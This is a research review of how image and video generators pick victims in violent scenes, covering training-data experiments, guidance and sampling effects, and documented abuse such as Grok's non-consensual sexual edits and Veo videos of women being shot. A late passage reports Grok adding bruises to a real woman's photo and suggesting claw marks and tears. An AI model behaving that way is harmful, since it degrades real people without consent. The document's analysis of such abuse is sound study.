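Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely models follow their data in general. They generated 100 images for each of 3,710 words for kinds of people, mostly social roles and occupations, with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts of the form "A picture of a sailor". For each word with enough examples in LAION-400M, they compared the share of women in the generated images with the share in the captioned images. A linear fit between the two shares accounted for about 64% of the variation between words.

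That relationship is strong enough to make copying a serious explanation for the sex of generated victims. The 64% figure describes how well the ranking and spacing of many words match between the training data and the generated images, not how much of any particular skew comes from the data. Many words also fall well off the line. The analysis excluded every generated image with more than one person, so it did not cover scenes that show both an attacker and a victim. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures captioned with the chosen words showed people who weren't white.

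### Training the same model with and without unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the training set. Comparing existing models can't show what violent training images do, because those models also differ in size, design and much of their other data. The researchers started with 7.94 million images and used LlavaGuard, a classifier for unsafe images, to flag 96,000 of them (1.2%) in categories that included violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. They removed the flagged images from one version of the training set, added duplicates of them to others, and also built smaller training sets.

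Each model generated 10,000 images. Of the prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial (written to elicit unsafe content), with 1,000 for each of nine categories. LlavaGuard also classified the outputs, and three other classifiers ranked the main versions in the same order.

| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share of training set | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
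| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

More unsafe images in training led to more unsafe outputs, with little further increase above 5%. The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of outputs as unsafe in every version, which is roughly its error rate.

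The smaller training sets make it possible to separate the proportion of unsafe images from their number. The second and sixth rows of the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but in the sixth they sit among one million images in total and not among eight. The unsafe output rate was 26.2% there, compared with 20.6%. When the proportion stayed at 1.2% and the number fell from 96,000 to 12,100, the rate hardly changed. (It did rise in the set of 100,000 images, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in such a small set.)

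Training was fixed at 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. About 2.5 million of these were unsafe when the proportion was 9.6%, and about 310,000 when it was 1.2%. A higher proportion therefore also meant a larger number of unsafe images, and the model might have been responding to the number. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained another version with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, which doubled the number without changing the proportion. The unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This was a single training run, but it supports the conclusion that proportion matters most.

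For the copying explanation, this implies that a few violent pictures can have an effect if they make up a large enough share of what the model is trained on. It may also imply that the mix of victims in those pictures matters more than their number, though the experiment did not test that.

### The unsafe images that remain at zero

The most important result for the rival explanation is in the first row, where 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe with every flagged image removed. This may be because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model only on images that all four classifiers labelled safe, which removed a further 14.7% of the set, and 13.6% of its outputs were unsafe. They also trained a model on about 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard, and 23.1% of its outputs were unsafe.

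The drop from 16.6% to 13.6% may partly be chance. When the researchers repeated the training at zero with five different random starting points, the average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. But far too many unsafe outputs remained for chance to explain, and no version had a rate close to zero.

Changing the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, had a larger effect than stricter filtering. An encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the rate at zero to 9.6%. Removing a single "unsafe direction" from the usual encoder's output did not reduce the rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining risk comes from the image generator's ability to combine safe elements into an unsafe picture.

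The categories differ in how much they depend on unsafe training images.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images | Outputs at 0% | Outputs at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 7.11% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.88% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.68% |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 2.29% |

The last two columns are shares of all 10,000 outputs. Violence was already the most common category with no unsafe images in the training data, at 70% of its rate at the highest dose. For nudity, the figure was 53%. This makes sense because a fight needs two people, raised arms and angry faces, which all appear in harmless pictures of sport or dancing, while a naked body is hard to assemble from pictures of clothed ones. Weapons dominated the unsafe training images, but their share of outputs rose by less than one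 percentage point, so a category's frequency in the training data is a poor guide to its effect.

The training set for the model at zero may still have included victims. The four filters remove images that count as unsafe, but pictures of a frightened woman, a man with a bandaged head or a child carried by a firefighter may well pass all of them. In the terms used for outputs, the filters remove explicit images and may leave borderline ones. A model could learn who gets hurt from these milder pictures and combine that with blood and knives learned from elsewhere.

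Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about real generators. FLUX and Midjourney generated the main training images, so any defaults those models had for victims could pass to the new model. The usual text encoder had learned from large amounts of text, and may associate "victim" with "woman" before any image is involved. Friedrich and colleagues did not record the sex, age or skin colour of anyone in the outputs.

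### Two accounts of where a victim's looks come from

A simple formula shows how the explanations could combine. Suppose a fraction *c* of generated victims take their looks from training images of victims, and the rest take theirs from ordinary pictures of people. If a group makes up a share *m* of the victims in the training images and a share *o* of the people in ordinary ones, its share among generated victims is

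*v* = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *o*.

The model only copies when *c* = 1 and only composes when *c* = 0. If women were 80% of the pictured victims and 40% of people in ordinary images, and *c* were 0.3, women would make up 52% of the generated victims. Real models don't divide their victims so neatly, and nobody has measured *c* or *m*. The 70% for violence refers to how often violence appears, not who suffers it, so it isn't an estimate of 1 − *c*.

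The ordinary share *o* is easier to estimate. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* reports that in a sample from Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images, 63.6% of the people were men and 62.5% were white. White men made up about 39% and Black women about 2%. Only 2.33% of people looked sad, afraid or angry, so a model trained on these images would have few examples of distress and many of smiling. The mix also depends on the setting. Of the women, 42.8% were posing, twice the figure for men, and men were far more likely to be playing sport. A composed victim would therefore come from pictures of similar places and activities, where the mix of people may differ from that of the whole dataset.

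For three common kinds of violent scene, the accounts lead to different expectations.

| Scene | If the model copies pictured victims | If the model composes from ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gang violence | Mostly young men, often Black where local crime news supplies the images | The people usually shown in groups on city streets |
| Domestic violence | Mostly women, and probably white women if coverage of missing people is a guide | Either member of the couples usually shown at home |
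| War | Civilians and soldiers from the conflicts that news sites photograph most, often Middle Eastern | The people usually shown in that setting, and mostly white if the prompt gives no location |

These expectations are loose, and the two accounts may even agree for gang violence. If ordinary street photographs that sites tag with "gang" mostly show young Black men, a model could produce a Black victim without any in its training data. Comparing the violent scene with a matched harmless one separates the accounts. A model that composes its victims should show much the same people whether the group on the corner is fighting or talking, so the harm-specific skew should be close to zero. If the model copies instead, the people in the violent scene should shift toward the victims in its data.

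Composing images from ordinary pictures only partly explains how models depict domestic violence. Ordinary pictures can explain why the image shows a white man and a white woman in their thirties in a kitchen, but not which of them has the black eye. That must come from something else, such as the text encoder, film stills, or the milder pictures of victims that filters leave in the training data. An even split between male and female victims would fit composition alone. If women were hurt in 90% of the images, the model must have learned from somewhere that women are usually the victims, even if every face came from a harmless photograph.

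The audits of generated images don't yet favour either account. Schneider and Hagendorff found that Black people's share was much higher in violent images than in sexual ones, which fits the crime captions in LAION, but the people counted may be attackers rather than victims. In Tang and colleagues' accident scenes, the person in crisis was a man in 85.67% of cases, well above men's 63.6% share in the Google sample. That share seems too high to reflect only ordinary pictures in general, but it could reflect ordinary pictures of riverbanks, platforms and roads. The models also had different training data.

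A more direct test would be to label the victims in violent outputs from the *No Safe Dose* models at 0% and at 9.6%, and compare their sex, age and skin colour. Friedrich and colleagues have released the models for research, along with the images. If the model copies explicit training images, the mix of victims should move towards the people those images show as the dose rises. If it mostly composes, the mix should stay about the same while the number of violent images grows. The existing outputs contain roughly 500 violent images at zero and 700 at the highest dose, so even if every one showed a single victim, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could be chance. More images would be easy to generate. Even if the mix stayed stable, the model could have learned its victims from the frightened and bruised people in the images that all the filters let through.

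## How a generator settles on a default victim

A model learns associations from its training data, but the system settles on a particular victim later, when it turns a prompt such as "a robber threatens someone in a car park at night" into an image. This takes several steps, and each can strengthen or weaken the learned associations. Researchers have studied how these steps affect the people shown, but apparently never in violent scenes.

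| Step | What it can settle about the victim | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A language model expands the prompt | Any detail it adds, such as "a young woman" | Occupations |
| The text encoder turns words into numbers | How far a word leans towards one group | Occupations |
| Early sampling steps | Layout, posture and usually sex | Occupations, nationalities |
| Later sampling steps | Expression, clothing, some signs of age | Occupations |
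| Guidance and other sampling settings | How often the favoured group appears | Occupations, faces, coloured digits |
| Two figures take on roles | Which of them is hurt | Pairs of occupations, actions such as chasing |

### The expanded prompt

In systems that put a language model in front of the image generator, the developer's standing instructions cause part of the skew. When Park and colleagues removed those instructions, far fewer gendered words appeared in the text decoded from neutral occupation prompts. With the instructions, similarity to the original prompts was 0.712 for male descriptions and 0.682 for female ones. Without them, it was 0.705 and 0.692, so the gap between the two shrank by more than half.

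Once the expanded prompt gives the victim a sex, the image generator's own default for sex hardly matters, but its defaults for other attributes still matter. Park and colleagues found that naming one attribute increased the skew in the others. For instance, prompts for a female civil engineer often produced white women with blonde hair. A language model that adds only the word "woman" could therefore affect the victim's skin colour too.

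Longer prompts can also make the pictures more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of Qwen-Image's pictures rose from 0.895 for prompts that named only an occupation to 0.934 for expanded descriptions. For another system, SANA1.5, it fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.867.

A language model that writes prompts for an image generator may have a different default victim from the generator. OpenAI's early text models wrote about male victims slightly more often, and if a similar model wrote the prompts for an image generator with a female default, the generator would show more male victims. Tests of an open image model on its own may therefore not apply to a product that adds a language model.

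### The text encoder

The text encoder can favour one group even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured this in CLIP, an encoder that many image models use, by comparing neutral job titles with male and female versions. "Firefighter" had a similarity of 0.971 to the male version and 0.919 to the female one. For "nurse" the figures were 0.951 and 0.973.

These differences are small, but they seem to carry over into the output. *FAIRT2V* (2026) examined 16 occupations in text-to-video generation, with 100 samples each. The shares of men and women in the videos closely matched the encoder's leaning. The encoder is a plausible cause because the same encoded text enters the calculation at every sampling step, but the match could also arise if the encoder and the video model had learned from similar web data.

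The same measurement would be easy to make for "victim", "stabbing victim" or "hostage". *A Friendly Face* (2023) reviews psychological research in which people rate men, white people and older people higher on agency, roughly the power to act. It predicts that low-agency words will produce younger, darker-skinned and female figures. A victim has little agency almost by definition, which would suggest a similar pattern for these prompts. But this is a hypothesis about describing people in general, and the accident scenes of Tang and colleagues count against a simple version of it, since most of the people in danger there were men and few had dark skin.

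### Early and late sampling steps

In the first sampling steps, the image is still close to pure noise, so only coarse shapes can form. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) compared pictures of men and women in 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same noise. In the four models tested, the difference in layout between the man's picture and the woman's reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of steps. The person's sex became recognisable at about the same time.

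They then used the prompt for one sex in the early steps and the prompt for the other sex in the rest. In three of the models, the sex requested after the switch appeared in only 50 to 81% of images. The fourth, PixArt-Σ, forms a person's sex later. If the early steps have begun to form a woman in the car park, the final image will probably show a woman.

Layout matters for violence because it also shows who is acting. In these pictures, the men tended to be doing the job while the women posed or stood idle, and this difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. An attack likewise needs an active figure and a passive one. A rough layout of one figure looming over another could lead the generator to make the attacker a man and the victim a woman, but nobody has tested this.

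*OASIS Uncovers* (2025) traced how individual pictures formed from nationality prompts. In one picture of an Iranian person, age and beard formed within three steps and sex at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. Steering can still change the person in later steps. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes a method that steers race, sex and age only after the first 15 steps, which preserves more of the picture's structure.

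Some details also form late without any steering. Chakraborty and colleagues had the early steps follow the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions, which removed 58 to 72% of the posture gap that the occupation had added. Differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13 to 28%, and the difference in age by 29 to 40%. (Before the correction, the women looked 1.8 to 9.1 years younger than the men on average, depending on the model.) A victim's posture may therefore be fixed well before the fear on her face or her exact age.

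### Guidance

At each step, a model that uses guidance predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Write *ε*(prompt) and *ε*(blank) for the two predictions and *w* for the guidance strength. The sampler then uses

*ε*(blank) + *w* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(blank)].

At *w* = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. In the standard idealisation, the sampler then produces each image with a probability proportional to *p*(image) × *p*(prompt given image)^*w*. If all images of a group fit the prompt equally well, the same rule holds for groups:

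share of a group ∝ *p*(group) × *p*(prompt given group)^*w*.

Suppose that women are 40% of the people a model shows without a prompt, and that the robbery prompt is twice as likely for a picture of a woman as for one of a man. At *w* = 1, women have a weight of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and men a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so women are 0.8/1.4 = 57% of the victims. With the same model at *w* = 3, the weight for women rises to 0.4 × 2³ = 3.2 while the weight for men stays at 0.6, so women are 3.2/3.8 = 84% of the victims. At *w* = 5, they are about 96%.

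In this formula, guidance amplifies the prompt's lean towards one sex, even if that sex is the minority. If women were 20% of the people generated without a prompt, they would be 33% of victims at *w* = 1 and 67% at *w* = 3. A harmless prompt that fits both sexes equally would leave women's share unchanged at any guidance strength. In the original example, that share would stay at 40%, so the harm-specific skew would be 17 points at *w* = 1 and 44 points at *w* = 3.

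*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such shifts in three generations of image models. The shares of men and women in various occupations changed with guidance strength. This also happened in models that developers had already corrected, because the correction had been fitted to one guidance strength. Kim and colleagues therefore split a skew into the part present at a reference strength and the part that guidance adds. In the example, with equal shares as the target and *w* = 1 as the reference strength, 7 points of the 34-point skew at *w* = 3 come from the model and 27 from guidance.

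### Why real samplers depart from the formula

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents the formula as an idealisation. It would be exact if the sampler could apply weights to finished images, but guidance acts on noisy images, each of which can turn into many finished ones. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the resulting error. The correct weight for a noisy image is the average of *p*(prompt given image)^*w* over the finished images it could become. The sampler instead averages *p*(prompt given image) first, then raises that average to the power *w*.

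Suppose that a noisy picture could become either of two images with equal probability, and that the prompt has a probability of 0.1 given one image and 0.9 given the other. At *w* = 1, the correct weight and the sampler's weight are both 0.5. At *w* = 3, the correct weight is (0.001 + 0.729)/2 = 0.365, but the sampler uses 0.5³ = 0.125, about a third of that. These errors accumulate over the run, and *What does guidance do?* (2024) cites a simple case in which the sampler provably misses the intended distribution.

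In practice, strong guidance may leave more variety than the formula predicts. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which the model FLUX-Klein split almost evenly between two kinds of picture, such as a subject facing left or right. For each prompt, they reused the same 512 noise patterns at every guidance strength. One kind became more common as guidance increased, but the other never disappeared. The kind that gained was the one the model produced when the researchers removed the coarse structure from the starting noise. The experiment did not measure people's sex or race, but if depictions of victims follow the same pattern, a generator with a strong female default would still occasionally show a man.

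### Other sampling settings

The formula also leaves out the number of steps, which can change the skew in a finished model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of images that matched the stereotype, presumably of a male lawyer, rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which would mean women's share fell from about 5% to about 1%. A score for image quality levelled off early while the skew kept growing, so a developer could use fewer steps to get somewhat more variety with little loss of quality.

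The effect was larger in a small model that Roos and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, where each digit had a usual background colour. Changing only the number of steps moved the share of digits with the usual colour from 46% to 74%. Adding fresh random noise during sampling also strengthened the bias, but only in the middle of the run, when the colour is decided. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to image lead to the usual colour, so a random jump is likely to land on one of them.

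One study tested guidance on images of digits and on a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. More guidance strengthened these associations. The bias was weaker than in the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and stronger than in the training data when guidance was strong.

In a model with ten digits, however, strong guidance removed grey backgrounds from pictures of the digit 9, even though grey was the usual background for that digit. Grey lies in the middle of the colour range, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average. The same could happen to people whose features lie between two extremes, such as those with medium skin tones, even if they were the most common victims in the training data. This is only an analogy, though, and medium skin was the most common label for people in danger in Tang and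 colleagues' accident scenes.

### When a model only seems to amplify

A generator can show a larger skew than its training images even if it copies them faithfully. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with their share in the training images. They measured amplification as how much further the generated share was from an even split than the training share. The amount of amplification depended heavily on which training images they used for the comparison.

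| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that contains the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| The original captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The reason is that 59.5% of the captions stated the person's sex, and captions did so more often when that sex was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the images of women had a caption that stated the person's sex, against 30% of the images of men. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention sex, and the share of men is higher in the mechanic images with those captions than in all the mechanic images in the dataset.

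When the prompts were the original captions, amplification was still 2.05 points for those without gender words. That is less than one might expect from the guidance formula, probably because clothing, setting and activity in detailed captions already determine the gender shown in most cases, leaving guidance little to change. Guidance can have more effect with short prompts, so the mismatch in wording between prompts and captions doesn't rule out real amplification by the sampler.

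Captions of violence also often state who was hurt, as in "woman stabbed outside station". Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of stabbing victims, 300 of them women, and the captions mention sex at the same rates as for mechanics. The captions without gender words cover 96 women and 490 men, so women make up 16% of these victims. A model that copied those images exactly would appear to amplify the skew by 14 points. In the copying formula from the previous section, *m*, the share of women among pictured victims, would be 16% for an unspecified prompt, not 30%.

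If caption writers usually mention the less expected sex, this effect would make prompts that don't specify the victim's sex produce the typical victim even more often, with more men in images of stabbings and more women in images of domestic assaults. However, no one has counted how often captions give a victim's sex. The right captions are also harder to find than those for occupations, because a search for "shot", for example, would return many captions for ordinary photographs.

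### Two people and two roles

When a generator depicts an attack, it usually has to assign the roles of attacker and victim to different people, and the sex it gives one can affect the sex it gives the other. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested this by asking DALL·E 3 for images of two people together, one in a job stereotyped as male and the other in a job stereotyped as female. Over 74% of the images showed a gender bias.

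The stereotype score is the percentage of people who fit the gender stereotype for their job minus the percentage who go against it. It rose from 10.00 when each person appeared alone to 47.38 when people appeared in pairs. The whole increase came from male-typed jobs, where the score rose from −30.00 to 49.74, while the score for female-typed jobs fell slightly, from 50.00 to 45.00. Men made up about 35% of the people in male-typed jobs when shown alone, possibly because of the diversity instructions OpenAI had added, and about 75% when shown in pairs. The single-person figures rest on only three images per job, but the difference is large.

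Wan and Chang also paired senior and junior roles within the same line of work. These pairs resemble attacker and victim more closely because one person has power over the other. The score rose from 4.62 to 18.98. They did not test violence, but the result suggests that balanced outputs for "an injured person" would be a poor guide to who gets hurt in "one person attacks another".

The guidance formula shows how one pairing could become the default. Suppose all four pairings of men and women are equally common without a prompt, and an assault prompt fits them in the proportions below.

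| Attacker and victim | Relative fit | Share at *w* = 1 | Share at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man attacks man | 2 | 25% | 11% |
| Man attacks woman | 4 | 50% | 86% |
| Woman attacks man | 1 | 12.5% | 1% |
| Woman attacks woman | 1 | 12.5% | 1% |

Guidance favours the best-fitting combination over all others, so moderate tendencies to show women as victims and men as attackers can merge into one standard scene of a man attacking a woman. Women's share of the victims rises from 62.5% to 88%, and men's share of the attackers from 75% to 97%. Attacks between men become less than half as common, even though they fit the prompt better than either pairing with a female attacker.

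A model may keep to a standard scene even when prompted for the opposite. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions, including chasing, carrying and feeding, each in a common and a reversed direction. When prompted for a mouse chasing a cat, the models tended to show a cat chasing a mouse. Yet they could show a mouse chasing a boy, which must also be rare in training images. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that the models fail partly because the reverse scene is very common, not only because the requested one is rare.

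The tests did not include attacks between people, and chasing was the closest action to violence. If the same thing happens with attacks, a prompt for a woman threatening a man could produce a man threatening a woman wherever that is the far more common picture. The prompt "one person threatens another" doesn't specify who threatens whom, so nothing in its wording counteracts the tendency toward the more common picture.

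## When users choose the victim

A generator's default victim matters only when the user doesn't specify one, and many users do. Someone who wants to see a woman hurt can write "a woman" in the prompt or attach a photograph of a particular woman. The violent images in circulation therefore reflect users' requests as well as generators' defaults, and in the cases that journalists and researchers have documented best, users chose most of the victims.

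### Videos of women being killed

*AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, describes Woman Shot A.I, a channel that started on 20 June 2025. It posted 27 videos and gained over 1,000 subscribers and more than 175,000 views. Watermarks showed that the videos were made with Veo, Google's video generator. YouTube removed the channel after 404 Media asked about it.

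Landymore's *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel Filled With Videos of Women* relays 404 Media's finding that the videos followed a formula in which a woman pleads with an armed man. The women included video game characters, Japanese schoolgirls and, in one video, Ukrainians facing Russian soldiers. The owner also ran polls in which subscribers voted on the next victims, with options that included "Japanese/Chinese" and a racial slur for Black people. The owner had opened ten Veo accounts to get round limits on the number of videos, and complained of paying around $300 a month for each.

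A run of 27 female victims is weaker evidence that the channel's owner asked for women if Veo mostly shows women as victims by default. If Veo's default were 50% women, such a run would be practically impossible by chance, but if it were 90%, the run would happen about 6% of the time. The channel's name and the polls are better evidence that the owner asked for women. The news reports don't reproduce the prompts, so it's unclear whether the owner also asked for a male attacker or Veo supplied one by default once the victim was a woman.

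Google told 404 Media that its tools "are built to follow the prompts a user provides", but its policies forbid violent content, as The Independent's *Graphic AI videos of women being murdered seen by thousands of people* reports. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told the newspaper that Google had too few guardrails in place. Google's statement and McGlynn's criticism are compatible, since the owner chose the victims and Veo accepted the requests.

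404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* found accounts on TikTok and X that specialised in such videos. One X account had posted dozens since mid-October 2025, mostly showing a "teenage girl". Some of the titles use those words, which suggests that the prompts did too, although an uploader can write a title after seeing the video.

Both cases prove that some people want videos of women being killed and that commercial generators have produced them, but they can't show what share of all violent videos have female victims. The accounts became news because they specialised in violence against women, and reporters are unlikely to cover a user who generates one street fight between men.

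### What users asked Grok to do

Editing photographs gave users a more direct way to choose a victim. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that users can tag in replies. After xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) note in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a picture of the target, generating the fake in private and posting it elsewhere.

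*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. The images were collected without a content filter. A Google vision model found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and labelled 81% of those people as presenting as women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these figures.

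Women appeared in 74% of all the images in the sample that showed a person. If each of those images showed one person, women made up about 65% of the people in ordinary clothes, compared with 81% of those in minimal attire. The 81% therefore reflects both a general preference for pictures of women and an additional preference for undressing them. It covers one holiday week, and it includes any pictures that people requested of themselves, because the category is based on clothing.

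The women also looked younger, with a median apparent age of 22.5, compared with 31.5 for the men. Of the women, 92% appeared to be under 30, compared with 40% of the men. These ages are rough because a model estimated them, but the gap is wide.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. Over 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post. Among users who requested images, 30.2% had a face in their profile picture, and a classifier labelled 83.1% of those faces male. The other users could differ, but a rough check of first names gave almost the same share of men.

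The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, counted requests made during a single hour on 7 January 2026. They included 1,168 about images of women and 457 about images of men, so women were the targets in 72% of these requests. CIR's *Grok'd* gives the year as 2025 in one place, which is an error because Grok did not yet have the editing feature then.

The kind of degradation differed by sex. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, with a focus on nudity, poses and body parts, compared with 66% of those about men. Users more often sought to ridicule men, asking Grok to make them fat, childish or feminine, or to turn them into ethnic caricatures such as a "terrorist". Applied to the counts, these percentages give about 1,145 sexualised requests about women and 302 about men, so women were the targets of 79% of the sexualised requests. Men were the targets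 of about 87% of the roughly 180 requests that were not sexualised.

CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, because X limits access to its data. If the search terms included names of women's clothes or body parts, they would have raised women's share of the sample. The sample also covers only one hour at the height of the trend, so it is better evidence of what the abuse looked like than of how often it happened.

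Estimates that cover more images give less information about the targets. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The estimate covers nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the share at 65%, or about 3 million images of men, women and children. It estimated that 23,000 of these showed children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the non-profit took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok had produced.

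The 41% and 65% figures come from analyses that covered different periods and used different methods, and the newspaper described its own figure as conservative. Dividing one by the other, which gives 63%, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate women's share of the people in sexualised images. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, the non-profit's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour, while the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, as Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports. Different definitions may explain part of that gap.

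### After the restrictions

On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical limits on editing real people into revealing clothes. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit images than the account on X.

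In the newest count, Fontana and colleagues repeatedly sampled Grok's latest public replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026, without searching for keywords, and collected about two million conversations. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A vision model flagged 2,643 of these as sexual edits of real people. One researcher reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of the edits may have been consensual.

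Of the people targeted, 80.9% presented as feminine and the rest as masculine. In a test sample, the model's labels for gender presentation matched human annotators' labels 99.5% of the time. The feminine share is almost identical to the 81% from December, but AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed sexual edits. The two figures can't show whether X's restrictions changed who was targeted.

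| Count | Period | Selection | People or requests counted | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | No content filter, one week | People in minimal attire | 81% |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Keyword search | Requests for abusive edits | 72% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Latest public replies at random times | Targets of confirmed sexual edits | 80.9% |

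Nine of the 839 users behind the last figure accounted for 20.3% of its 1,526 cases, or about 310. If those nine had asked only for women, and each case had one target, women's share of the remaining cases would be about 76%. A share of images isn't the same as a share of users, because one persistent person can shift it noticeably.

### Requests for injury and restraint

Most of the material in these counts is sexualised, and much of it shows no violence within the scene. But some users asked Grok to show people being hurt. Dupré's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women* describes images in which users had asked for black eyes, bruises and restraints, or for a woman to "look scared". Many of the targets were online models and sex workers. Fugardi's *How Grok’s Deepfake Technology Is Being Weaponized Against Women Online*, an article for the Southern Poverty Law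 Center, an American civil rights group, documents requests for bruises, blood, bondage and tears.

Many of these requests are for borderline output, which a provider's rules may allow even when the user wants to show a real woman being abused.

None of these sources reports how often users request violence. Fugardi cites Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who analyzed about 500 posts in which users prompted Grok. Nearly three-quarters were non-consensual requests to remove or add clothing in images of women and children. The rest can't be used to estimate violent requests, because they could include harmless ones, and users who ask to change someone's clothes can also ask for bruises.

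Fontana and colleagues sorted their cases into 11 types of request, including more revealing clothes, costumes and poses. None of the types covers injury or restraint, but this doesn't show that such requests were rare, because the researchers looked only for sexual images. An image of a bruised but fully clothed woman would not have qualified. They also dropped a twelfth type, "Non-Consensual/Forced Change", because it was too broad to identify a particular kind of edit. Requests for ropes or blood could have been counted under "visual effects or props", which appeared in 25.5% of the cases, or among the 4% that fitted no type.

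In the December sample, Bouchaud also found Islamic State propaganda that included images of executions. The report gives no number for these images and doesn't describe the victims. The 81% figure for women in minimal attire doesn't measure women's share of the victims in either the propaganda or the edits with bruises.

Fugardi's article also describes a test in which the user chose the person but Grok suggested some of the harm, which makes it harder to attribute the violence to the user alone. On 19 January, a researcher uploaded photographs of a woman to the Grok app and asked it to add bruises. Grok complied, then suggested adding claw marks and tattered clothes. When the researcher asked only for a beach in the background, Grok suggested adding tears to the woman's face. If users accept such suggestions, a log of their requests will record some of them as user demand. The researcher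 tested only photographs of a woman, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have suggested tears for a man.

### What regulators have found

Regulators have had to decide how responsible providers are for what users request. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had violated the country's private-sector privacy law by launching Grok's image tool without proper safeguards. Many of the resulting deepfakes targeted women and children. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner held the companies responsible because their service generates the deepfakes, and found the current safeguards insufficient. The companies disputed the findings, and the commissioner has no power to make them comply.

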